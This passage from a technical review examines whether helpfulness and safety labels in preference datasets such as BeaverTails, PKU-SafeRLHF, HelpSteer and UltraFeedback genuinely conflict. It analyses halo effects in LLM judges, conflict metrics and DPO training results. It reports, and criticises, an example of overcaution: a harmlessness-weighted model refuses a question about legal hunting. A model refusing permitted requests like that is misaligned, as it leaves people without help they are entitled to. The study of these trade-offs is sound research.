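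Sunkavalli then had the six cheapest models score each criterion in a separate call. This took 3,750 calls, enough for about 125 essays. On the same essays, the median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this exploratory test after registering the main study, and essay marking differs from rating chatbot responses. Still, the result suggests that the separate prompts in UltraFeedback reduced the halo effect without removing it. Each prompt contains the same response, so the judge's overall impression of it can still affect every rating.

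Changing one aspect of a response and having the judge rate it again is a more direct test than a correlation, because it can show that the change caused several scores to move. In the vitamin D example, a researcher could replace "fat-soluble" with "water-soluble" and change nothing else. The truthfulness score should fall, and the helpfulness score may reasonably fall too, because a helpful answer has to be correct. The instruction-following score should stay the same, since the response addresses the question as fully as before. A drop in that score would indicate a halo effect. Adding repetitive sentences would similarly test whether length raises truthfulness scores.

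If AI ratings of two attributes correlate much more strongly than careful human ratings of the same responses, the AI judge is probably merging the two attributes. Two studies from 2026 made comparisons of this kind, and neither found AI judges clearly worse than trained people.

Sunkavalli used English essays from two datasets, and trained raters had already scored each essay on several traits. The table gives the residual halo from a joint analysis of human and AI raters.

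| Essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The medians favour the AI judges, but Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for people and models, had the opposite result. The human figures also depended heavily on the analysis. When the analysis included only human raters, their residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26.

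*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how AI judges, experts and crowdworkers rated summaries on four criteria. It applied Krippendorff's alpha, which usually measures agreement between raters, to pairs of criteria scored by the same source. Higher values mean that the source distinguished less between the criteria. The average was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, close to the experts' average and far below the crowdworkers'. But the AI judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts, so their judgements may differ despite the similar averages.

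Alpha also falls when one criterion generally gets higher scores than another, even if the two are perfectly correlated. A low alpha is therefore weaker evidence that the criteria are distinct than a low correlation.

The original UltraFeedback paper has no comparable test of the individual aspects. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback, and choose a winner or declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. Because the students judged the responses overall, GPT-4 could agree with them this often without distinguishing truthfulness from helpfulness. Agreement with people would also be an imperfect standard, since people show halo effects too.

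### Hummer's measure of conflict

In *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a metric called Alignment Dimension Conflict, which measures how much accuracy a reward model loses on other dimensions when it receives extra training on one. A dimension is an attribute with its own set of preference pairs.

1. Train a reward model, starting from Llama 2 7B, for 1,000 steps on all the dimensions in a dataset. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 test pairs for each dimension.
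2. Make one copy of the model per dimension, and train each copy for another 4,000 steps on that dimension alone.
3. Measure each copy's accuracy on all the other dimensions, and count any gain as zero.
4. Square the losses and average them, first within each copy and then across copies.

For *n* dimensions, let *u*<sub>s</sub> be the first model's accuracy on dimension *s*, and let *v*<sub>i,s</sub> be the accuracy on *s* of the copy trained further on dimension *i*. Then

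$$\text{ADC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq i}\big(\min(v_{i,s} - u_s,\ 0)\big)^2$$

To build a dataset with less conflict, the researchers started from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared 400 pairs of responses and named the quality that made one better. The researchers reduced the resulting 37 qualities to accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 then rated the responses on each quality separately, and each pair was assigned to the quality on which its two ratings differed most. An earlier attempt had listed all the qualities in one prompt, but GPT-4 chose those near the top of the list too often.

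| Dataset | Dimensions | Alignment Dimension Conflict | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2 | 85.04 | 9.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 67.23 | 8.2 |
| Hummer, without special sampling | 6 | 14.35 | 3.8 |

The special sampling gives more training examples to dimensions on which the model is doing badly, and it lowers Hummer's figure to 11.04. To make the comparison fairer, the table shows Hummer's figure without this sampling. Wu and colleagues describe conflict in existing datasets as 8 to 10 times higher than in Hummer, but without the sampling the ratios are 5.9 for HH-RLHF and 4.7 for UltraFeedback. Squaring also exaggerates the contrast. If we take square roots, which are closer to the size of a typical loss, the ratios are 2.4 and 2.2.

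Some of Hummer's advantage probably comes from removing difficult pairs. The researchers kept only pairs whose summed UltraFeedback scores differed by a threshold of 4 points, which cut about 100,000 pairs to 46,000. With such a large gap, one response is likely to be better on most aspects, so the aspect ratings are less likely to favor different responses. The figures do not separate the effect of this filter from that of the new dimensions.

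### Why attributes can correlate positively and still interfere

Alignment Dimension Conflict ranges from 0 to a theoretical maximum of 10,000 (the square of a 100-percentage-point loss). Unlike a correlation between ratings, it also depends on the model and the length of training. It can be high even when the ratings have a strong positive correlation.

Suppose that helpfulness and truthfulness favour the same response in 80 of 100 pairs, which gives a tau of +0.6. A reward model trained on both gets 72 of those 80 pairs right. In the other 20, the two attributes favour different responses, so the model can match only one of them, and it matches each one 10 times. Its accuracy is therefore 82% on both attributes.

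After more training on helpfulness alone, the model still gets the same 72 pairs right but picks the more helpful response in 18 of the 20 disputed pairs. Its accuracy rises to 90% on helpfulness and falls by 8 percentage points to 74% on truthfulness. The square of that loss is 64. If training on truthfulness has the same effect in reverse, the metric is also 64, which is close to UltraFeedback's 67.23 even though the two attributes agree on four out of five pairs in this example.

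Accuracy can also fall when the attributes do not disagree, because a model trained for a long time on one kind of data may overfit to it or forget what it learned from another. The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF come from different conversations, so the dataset's 85.04 may be partly due to the change of prompts.

Random variation also raises the metric, because gains cannot offset losses. If accuracy is around 70%, sampling error from 1,000 test pairs could alone raise the result by up to about 2. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, the changes in accuracy averaged zero, and the metric rose as the changes became more spread out. A dataset on which training is unstable would therefore appear to have more conflict.

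### A test of safety from outside the dataset

Wu and colleagues also measured how training on UltraFeedback's aspects affects safety. They used prompts designed to provoke harmful output, each with a safe response and a harmful one, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. The model trained on all four aspects did so 46.6% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

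Further training on instruction following raised the rate by 8.5 percentage points according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 10.4. Training on truthfulness raised it by 3.5 points, and training on honesty lowered it by 0.3. For comparison, a model trained on HH-RLHF started at 46.2%. Its rate rose by 6.2 points with more training on helpfulness and fell by 22.5 points with more training on harmlessness.

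The increase for instruction following makes sense because a harmful response to a harmful request follows the instruction. It is evidence that rewarding this aspect alone can work against safety on prompts where the two conflict. It does not show how often they conflict in ordinary use. It also gives no correlation between safety and any UltraFeedback rating, because the safe and harmful labels came from a separate test set.

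## Human labels that judge helpfulness and safety separately

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, both from a group at Peking University, include the safety judgement that UltraFeedback lacks. Annotators compared each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so an analyst can count how often the two judgements match. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected labels the same way for a training method that maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit.

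### A safety label first, then two rankings

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues took the opening questions from red-teaming conversations and had Alpaca-7B, a small open-weight model, write several answers to each. Crowdworkers then judged the answers in two stages.

1. A crowdworker checks the question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime. The answer earns a "safe" label only if the exchange poses no risk in any category. A harmful question can still end in a safe label if the answer removes the risk.
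2. A crowdworker sees all the answers to one question, with their safety labels, and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one.

The researchers abandoned single-stage annotation after two weeks. Crowdworkers disagreed so much about what made an answer harmless that a large part of the rankings was unusable. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% when crowdworkers were first asked about specific harms. In the finished dataset, 44.64% of the labels are "safe" and 55.36% are "unsafe".

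PKU-SafeRLHF keeps the two stages but has 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. GPT-4 suggests labels and explains them, and human annotators decide.

Annotators in both projects knew an answer's safety label when they ranked its helpfulness. This could create a correlation between the two judgements that the answer's text alone would not produce. For example, an annotator who disapproves of an unsafe answer might also rank it lower for helpfulness.

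### Whether a harmful answer can count as helpful

BeaverTails annotators had to rank helpfulness only by whether an answer gave the questioner what they wanted, without considering safety or correctness. Law and morality did not matter, according to the instructions, because "what is important is to get the job done!" For a question about planning a crime, "the more detailed and implementable the response, the more helpful it is."

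The harmlessness ranking was less strictly separated from helpfulness. Under the instructions, a flat refusal counts as safe, but an answer with more advice, facts and legal or moral guidance ranks as safer. A more informative safe answer can therefore rank higher on both measures, while an unsafe answer that adds usable detail should rank higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness. These rules alone would produce a positive correlation between the two rankings among safe answers and a negative one among unsafe answers.

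The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines define helpfulness differently, so the two datasets do not measure quite the same attribute.

| | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Excluded from helpfulness | First consideration in helpfulness |
| Other signs of helpfulness | Specific, persuasive, on topic | Informative, concise, follows instructions |
| Harmful answer can be more helpful | Yes | Yes |
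| Harm categories | 14 | 19, with three levels of severity |
| Source of the labels | Crowdworkers | Annotators with suggestions from GPT-4 |

In one PKU-SafeRLHF example, two responses explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one counts as better because it gives the same information. The guidelines also warn annotators that safety "often conflicts with the other three dimensions" (accuracy, information and instruction following), "especially for unsafe queries". Annotators who had read this may have expected a conflict and been more likely to record one.

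In the published cases, the helpfulness and safety labels sometimes favor the same response and sometimes favor different ones. In one case, a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response describes a method, and the other warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. Annotators marked the lawful response as both more helpful and less harmful. Under the BeaverTails instructions, the bribery plan would probably have counted as more helpful, since it does what the user asked. In another case, two responses explain how to break into a government database. Both are unsafe, and annotators judged one more helpful and the other less harmful.

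### How far annotators agree

The table shows how often annotators agreed. The last column rescales these figures so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Project | Judgement | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | More helpful | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails | Less harmful | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| Safe RLHF | More helpful | 69.00% | 0.38 |
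| Safe RLHF | Less harmful | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF | One combined preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |

Annotators agree fairly well on whether an answer is safe, but only modestly on which of two answers is safer or more helpful. This much noise in the rankings pulls any correlation between helpfulness and safety towards zero.

The combined preference comes from a test by Dai and colleagues, who had crowdworkers compare responses from the first round of training again, this time giving a single overall choice. Crowdworkers agreed with each other less than when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones.

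A combined choice is harder when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one, because each annotator has to decide which attribute matters more. For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that each annotator picked one of the two attributes at random for every pair and judged by that alone. Two annotators would use the same attribute half of the time and agree at the rates in the table. The other half of the time, one would judge helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and they would agree on 46% to 50% of pairs if the attributes are close to unrelated. Overall agreement would be 57% to 59%. If everyone put safety first, it would be about 66.5%. The observed 61.65% lies between these, so crowdworkers seem to have only partly shared a rule for weighing the attributes.

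For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but they do not give separate figures for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers could see GPT-4's suggestions, so their agreement is weaker evidence of reliable labels than if they had labeled without them.

### What a conflict ratio of 53.83% means

The most direct published measure of the relation between helpfulness and safety labels is the conflict ratio of 53.83% from Li and colleagues. They attribute it to BeaverTails, but the "BeaverTails-10K" subset in their paper links to PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, an early release of about 10,000 pairs. The figure therefore applies to that release rather than to BeaverTails, and it may not hold for later releases of PKU-SafeRLHF. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also mixes the two names, describing a BeaverTails task whose preference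 labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Li and colleagues see a "strong conflicting nature" in this ratio, but it converts to a tau of only −0.08.

With 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the ratio is about half a percentage point, so the excess of 3.83 points over an even split is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The response an annotator marks as more helpful is also the less harmful one 46% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second BeaverTails annotator judging helpfulness would agree with the first about 62% of the time.

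Li and colleagues compare this ratio with three from HelpSteer.

| Dataset | Attributes | Conflict ratio | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | 2 | 53.83% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 93.75% |

Tied scores probably explain much of the strong agreement that HelpSteer's low ratios seem to show. The expected ratios assume that every attribute favours one response or the other. This holds for PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators had to choose, but HelpSteer's ratings can be equal. Li and colleagues removed pairs with equal correctness or verbosity scores from their training data, but do not state how they treated ties when calculating the ratios.

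The correlations in HelpSteer suggest that its conflict ratios count ties as agreement. The ratio for all five attributes is 17.94%, and the ratio for any two of them cannot be higher. But correctness and verbosity have a pooled correlation between about 0.23 and 0.37, which would normally put them in conflict on 38% to 43% of untied pairs. To conflict on no more than 17.94% of pairs, they would need a within-prompt correlation of at least 0.85, which is hard to believe for ratings of accuracy and wordiness. If ties did count as agreement, the HelpSteer ratios are too low to convert to tau, and part of the contrast with PKU-SafeRLHF comes from the form of the ratings.

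### Pairs with two safe, two unsafe or one safe response

A tau of −0.08 is an average over three kinds of pair, and the instructions give reasons to expect a different relation in each.

- **Two safe responses.** Both rankings reward useful information, so they should tend to agree. The main exception is a response that is helpful because it goes further into a sensitive subject.
- **Two unsafe responses.** The more complete set of harmful instructions is more helpful and usually more dangerous, so the rankings should tend to conflict.
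- **One safe and one unsafe response.** The safe response always wins on harmlessness. Whether the rankings conflict depends on what it offers in place of the harmful content. A bare refusal will probably lose on helpfulness, and a lawful alternative may win.

Mixed pairs, which contain one safe and one unsafe response, matter most for the question of whether safety reduces helpfulness. Only they represent the choice an assistant faces when someone makes a dangerous request. Their harmlessness order is also the most reliable because it follows from the safe or unsafe label, on which annotators agree much more often than they do on rankings. In a pair of safe responses, the one ranked "less harmful" may only have a more neutral tone.

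Neither Ji and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report how often the more helpful response is also the safer one in each group. These figures cannot be worked out from the overall ratio, because very different patterns can produce the same ratio. The following table shows two invented patterns that each give a conflict ratio of 53.8% across 1,000 pairs.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Agreeing pairs, pattern A | Tau | Agreeing pairs, pattern B | Tau |
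|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe | 200 | 130 | +0.30 | 160 | +0.60 |
| Two unsafe | 300 | 120 | −0.20 | 152 | +0.01 |
| One safe | 500 | 212 | −0.15 | 150 | −0.40 |
| All | 1,000 | 462 | −0.08 | 462 | −0.08 |

The conflict in the mixed pairs is slight in Pattern A and substantial in Pattern B, where the strong agreement between safe responses hides it. PKU-SafeRLHF is public and contains both preferences and both safety labels for each pair, so a few lines of code would be enough to check which pattern is closer to the real data.

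Some published counts help estimate the size of the groups. In BeaverTails, 44.64% of answers are safe, so two answers drawn at random would form a mixed pair, with one safe and one unsafe, 49% of the time. The real share should be lower because some questions are more dangerous than others, so answers to the same question tend to be both safe or both unsafe.

*Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes a subset of 9,733 of the 83,400 pairs in a release of PKU-SafeRLHF. The subset contains only benign data on which the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences agree. If "benign" means that both responses are labeled safe, at least 11.7% of all pairs are safe pairs with matching preferences. If the overall agreement rate of 46% also holds in this release, these make up at least a quarter of all pairs with matching preferences. The agreement rate among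 safe pairs is unknown because the paper does not give the total number of benign pairs.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found very different proportions when it used a stricter judge, GPT-4o-mini, to relabel the responses in 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the "safer" responses unsafe and 2.1% of the other responses safe. Only 16.0% of pairs had a safe response that annotators had preferred over an unsafe one.

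| GPT-4o-mini's labels | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 81.9% |
| "Safer" response safe, other unsafe | 16.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% |
| "Safer" response unsafe, other safe | 0.3% |

GPT-4o-mini labeled both responses safe in only 1.8% of pairs, far below the 11.7% minimum from the annotators' labels, so it must have used a different standard for safety. The results of splitting the data by kind of pair would therefore depend on whose safety labels an analyst used. By GPT-4o-mini's standard, the harmlessness preference in this dataset is mostly a choice between two harmful responses. A correlation based on that preference is little evidence of how much helpfulness a response loses by being safe.

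The content of the mixed pairs matters too. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) notes that many harmlessness pairs in its PKU-SafeRLHF training set contrast a refusal-style response with a clearly unsafe one. Refusals are a weak test of whether a response can be both safe and helpful, because they omit both the harmful content and the help.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found a similar problem in HH-RLHF. They read about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless. Of these, 43.7% were harmful, and 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained the danger. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers often treat the trade-off between helpfulness and safety as inevitable when it partly comes from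 oversimplified goals and poor data. Their figures support this for HH-RLHF, because a model that learns to prefer failed answers will become less helpful whether or not safety requires it.

A conflict ratio also doesn't measure how much is at stake in each pair. Vu and colleagues give two examples of conflicting pairs, scored with reward models. In one, a response that gives out a senator's address beats a refusal by about 10 points on helpfulness and loses by about 45 on harmlessness. In the other, a user asks for help with a phishing website, and one response declines and offers legitimate guidance while the other only declines. The response with guidance gains far more in helpfulness than it loses in harmlessness. Both pairs count as one conflict each, but only the first involves a serious choice between helping and preventing harm.

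### The many kinds of harm behind one label

A single safety label covers harms that have little in common. Ji and colleagues calculated the correlations among the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF. The correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55, so they share only 30% of their variance. Insults also tend to occur with discrimination, and privacy violations with cybercrime. Most other correlations are low, and some are negative, such as the one between mental manipulation and cybercrime. In BeaverTails, the correlation between discrimination and hate speech is 0.41.

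The low and negative correlations partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. They generated prompts for one category at a time, so a prompt about hacking, for example, would seldom lead to a response that also involved animal abuse. The correlations therefore show which labels overlap in this dataset, not how harms relate in general.

The correlation between safety and helpfulness may differ between categories of prompt, in which case a single overall figure depends on the mix of prompts. For example, a request for someone's home address leaves little room for an answer that is both safe and satisfying. A question from a student who wants to get back at a bully leaves more, because advice about resolving the conflict may serve the student well. Neither dataset paper reports conflict ratios by category.

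The number of harm categories flagged in a response is also a poor measure of how harmful it is. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found that a response flagged in several categories was not necessarily worse than a response flagged in one. A safety score made by adding up the flags would therefore measure something different from the annotators' harmlessness ranking.

### What conflicting labels do to training

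Conflicting pairs can hinder training even when the attributes are almost unrelated overall. Li and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They drew equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. One experiment used helpfulness and harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, and the other used correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer.

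The simplest version of the method shows why conflicts are a problem. Let *z* be how far training has moved the model towards the more helpful response in a pair, with *z* = 0 at the start, and let *w* be the weight on helpfulness. If the other response is less harmful, the combined loss is

$$L(z) = -w \log \sigma(z) - (1 - w) \log \sigma(-z), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The slope of this loss is σ(*z*) − *w*, so the loss is lowest when σ(*z*) = *w*. With equal weights, that happens at *z* = 0, so the pair doesn't train the model to prefer either response. When both attributes favour the same response, the loss keeps falling as *z* grows, and the whole pair counts towards both goals.

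Li and colleagues ran the test with two more elaborate methods. DPO soups trains one model per attribute and then averages their parameters. MODPO uses a model trained on one attribute to adjust the training for the other. They measured the results on the safety data with the Peking University group's reward and cost models, and the results on HelpSteer with another published reward model.

With both methods, scores on both attributes fell as the share of conflicts rose. At 90%, the models from DPO soups were hardly better than the model before training, as one would expect from averaging two models trained on almost opposite labels. Scores fell more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. A stronger starting model, Llama 2 7B, showed the same pattern on the safety data.

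But with fewer conflicts in the training data, changing the weights did less to shift the models' balance between the attributes. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the selected data was less varied. For the 0% condition, a simpler explanation is that the two sets of labels are identical without conflicts, so training for helpfulness is the same as training for harmlessness.

The experiment measures the damage from conflicts, not how common they are, because the researchers set the proportion of conflicting pairs. Selecting pairs by conflict probably changed the balance of safe, unsafe and mixed pairs, which could account for part of the decline. Even so, the experiment explains how a ratio of 53.83% can be a practical problem while being close to what unrelated attributes would give.

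When two responses conflict, a third may still do well on both attributes. Li and colleagues had their models write new responses for 2,500 conflicting pairs in the safety data and kept 2,102 that seemed to beat both originals on both attributes. This was a lenient test because they used models they had trained themselves to do the scoring. The outside reward models rated the new responses much less harmful than even the safer originals, but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful originals.

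Training on separate labels has improved both helpfulness and safety. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues reduced the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model well above the original for helpfulness. OpenAI had a similar result when it trained a GPT-5 reasoning model to give the most useful answer that stays within safety limits instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), human reviewers gave this model a safety score of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the earlier o3, and it won 56% of the helpfulness comparisons. A new model can improve on both attributes even if its most helpful answers are still its least safe, so these comparisons between models do not show how the two ratings correlate among answers to the same prompt.

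## Correlations between the scores of helpfulness and safety reward models

Researchers can also measure how helpfulness and safety are related without asking people to judge each pair of responses. They sample responses from one language model, score each response with a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model, and correlate the two sets of scores. The scores are easy to produce and rarely tie, but they reflect how the reward models behave rather than how people rate the responses.

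Reward model scores have shown a much stronger conflict between helpfulness and safety than human labels have. The labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K conflict on 53.83% of pairs, while the two reward models that Lee and colleagues tested disagree on about 74%.

### Strong negative correlations in dialogue

Lee and colleagues started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on example responses but not yet trained towards helpfulness or harmlessness. It answered test prompts from HH-RLHF and BeaverTails in up to 128 tokens. The agreement rates are averages over several versions of an instruction in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". These instructions barely changed this model's responses.

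The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers were two small reward models, built on GPT-2 Large, that Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) had used in *Rewards-in-Context*. One was trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness comparisons. The humor scorer was a classifier that gives higher scores to brief, casual replies.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues also scored summaries of Reddit posts, using two models that predict which summaries people prefer and a detector of whether a summary is faithful to the post. The last column of the table shows the agreement rates converted to Kendall's tau.

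| Scores compared | Responses to | Agreement rate | Spearman | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% | −0.652 | −0.48 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.657 | −0.48 |
| Humor and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.431 | −0.29 |
| Humor and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.351 | −0.23 |
| Summary preference and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% | −0.191 | −0.13 |
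| Second preference model and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.8% | −0.185 | −0.12 |

Lee and colleagues describe the summary scores as nearly independent of the faithfulness scores, and the correlations matched what happened in training. When they trained a model to follow different weights on the second summary preference model and faithfulness, it wrote almost the same summaries whatever the weights. On BeaverTails, the weights changed the responses a great deal. When asked which animals a person can hunt for fun, the model with all the weight on helpfulness listed some. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. Hunting is legal in many places, so this refusal withholds help without preventing an obvious harm.

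### Whether the compared responses share a prompt

Lee and colleagues do not state whether the responses in each pair answer the same prompt. Their figures suggest that most do not. If scores follow a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation ρ fixes the agreement rate *a* for pairs drawn from the same pool of responses:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

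The formula gives 26.4% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, close to the reported 26.1%. In all six rows, it is within 0.7 percentage points of the reported rate. The simplest explanation is that both measures describe the same pool, in which nearly every pair combines responses to two different prompts. The close match doesn't prove this, because same-prompt pairs could happen to show the same association.

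Pooling could account for much of the correlation. Both scorers are Bradley-Terry models, so their scores may contain arbitrary offsets that differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose that differences between prompts make up the same share *b* of the variance in both scores. Then

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = b\, r_{\text{between}} + (1 - b)\, r_{\text{within}}$$

where *r*<sub>between</sub> is the correlation between the prompts' average scores. A Spearman correlation of −0.657 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about −0.67. If 30% of the variance lies between prompts, the within-prompt correlation must be −0.53 or stronger. It could be zero only if at least 67% of the variance lies between prompts. The bias could also run the other way. If some prompts draw high scores from both models, the pooled figure understates the conflict among answers to a single prompt.

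### Scores for responses to the same prompt

In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took each pair of responses to the same prompt in HH-RLHF and subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The subtraction cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt. If the two differences have opposite signs, the scorers favor different responses.

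Xu and colleagues found that helpfulness and safety scores conflicted in a "substantial fraction" of pairs and took this as a sign of fundamental disagreement between the two values. But independent scores would also conflict in a substantial fraction of pairs.

In each round of training, Vu and colleagues used their models to generate three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then formed pairs from the responses. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they scored the responses with the helpfulness reward model and the cost model that Dai and colleagues released with *Safe RLHF*, reversing the sign of the cost so that higher means safer. Of the pairs their method selected for labelling, 50–60% were conflicts, which converts to a tau between 0 and −0.20.

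The selection rule favours conflicts between scorers because it selects pairs on which a scorer is likely to disagree with the model's current preference, and the model cannot agree with both scorers when they conflict. The conflict ratio among all candidate pairs is therefore probably no higher than 50–60%, far below the 74% in Lee and colleagues' test. Vu and colleagues used different scorers and newer language models, so the shared prompts may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the available same-prompt evidence is closer to independence than to a correlation of −0.65.

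### Real trade-offs and uninformative conflicts

Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts, which involve a genuine trade-off, from uninformative ones, which occur between two responses of the same kind. Each difference in the table is the first response's score minus the second's.

| First and second response | Helpfulness difference | Harmlessness difference | Harmlessness scores | Conflict |
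|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a senator's supposed home address; declines | +10.09 | −45.38 | −30.25 and 15.13 | Informative |
| Declines to help with phishing but offers lawful guidance; only declines | +16.87 | −6.19 | 12.31 and 18.50 | Informative |
| Two refusals to give the address, with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 | 12.19 and 9.50 | Uninformative |
| Two bare refusals to help with emotional manipulation | +1.98 | −2.62 | 18.00 and 20.62 | Uninformative |

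Vu and colleagues count the phishing pair as informative because it can teach a model to decline more usefully. Its conflict differs from the one in the address pair because both phishing responses score well above zero, the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe, while the address responses fall on opposite sides of it.

The two uninformative conflicts come from small score differences, which could easily reverse with slightly different wording. Vu and colleagues sampled training labels at random, using the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula to convert score differences into probabilities. In the third pair, the helpfulness gap of 0.25 gives the higher-scoring response only a 56% chance of being labeled more helpful. The 10.09-point gap in the address pair makes the label almost certain to favor the higher-scoring response.

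Other published examples suggest that the scores are not strongly opposed when every response is safe. Three differently trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B declined or redirected the user on all five harmful requests, and all 15 responses scored above zero for harmlessness. In seven of the 15 pairs of responses to the same request, the two reward models gave the higher score to different responses. On four of the five requests, the response with the lowest helpfulness score also had the lowest harmlessness score. One of these was the reply "I can't help with that", which scored −8.69 for helpfulness and 5.75 for harmlessness. A longer refusal to the same request, which explained why the behaviour was wrong, scored higher on both (−3.59 and 17.75).

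Vu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the strengths of their method, so seven in 15 is not an estimate for the whole dataset. But the cases show how much the mix of responses matters. For the address request, the researchers printed four responses, three of which were refusals. All six pairs conflict, and three of those pairs consist of two refusals.

The distinction also affects training. Vu and colleagues tried replacing every conflicting pair with one on which the scorers agreed. This lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. On safety data, such a filter removes pairs in which a refusal with lawful guidance beats a bare refusal on helpfulness, as well as pairs that differ only in phrasing.

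Xu and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove conflicting pairs on purpose. They first put the two score gaps on a common scale, then calculate a consistency score from the helpfulness gap *g*<sub>h</sub> and the harmlessness gap *g*<sub>s</sub>:

$$VC = \frac{g_h + g_s}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{g_h^2 + g_s^2}}$$

*VC* is 1 when both scorers rate the chosen response higher by the same amount and 0 when the gaps cancel out. A threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs where neither scorer rates the rejected response higher. It therefore also removes pairs where the scorers agree with each other but disagree with the human label, for which *VC* can be as low as −1.

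Xu and colleagues report better results with filtering, but they train a separate model for each value and then average the models' parameters. Conflicting data can change those parameters in ways that do not average well. Vu and colleagues train a single model on both values, so it can learn from a conflicting pair without a later merging step. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how often helpfulness and safety conflict.

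### Training on positively correlated rewards

Yang and colleagues report two positive correlations between other rewards but give no coefficient for helpfulness and harmlessness. They wanted to know how their training method would perform when two rewards mostly agreed.

Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a language model to produce each training response from a prompt that includes that response's scores. Users can then state the scores they want in the prompt. Researchers vary the requested scores to trace a Pareto front, the set of results for which one reward can rise only if another falls.

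The first test used two general preference models trained on very similar data. Their scores correlated at 0.60 on HH-RLHF. The second test used formulas to measure verbosity (the number of characters in a summary) and complexity (the summary's Flesch-Kincaid reading grade). The two measures correlated at 0.35 on the Reddit data.

Neither test produced a clear Pareto front. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the correlation, concentrated on one reward and ignored the other. Alternatively, there may have been little trade-off, which is how Lee and colleagues explain their summary results. That explanation fits the two preference models better than the two formulas, because character count and reading grade share only 12% of their variance. A more controllable model should therefore be able to write long, simple summaries and short, difficult ones.

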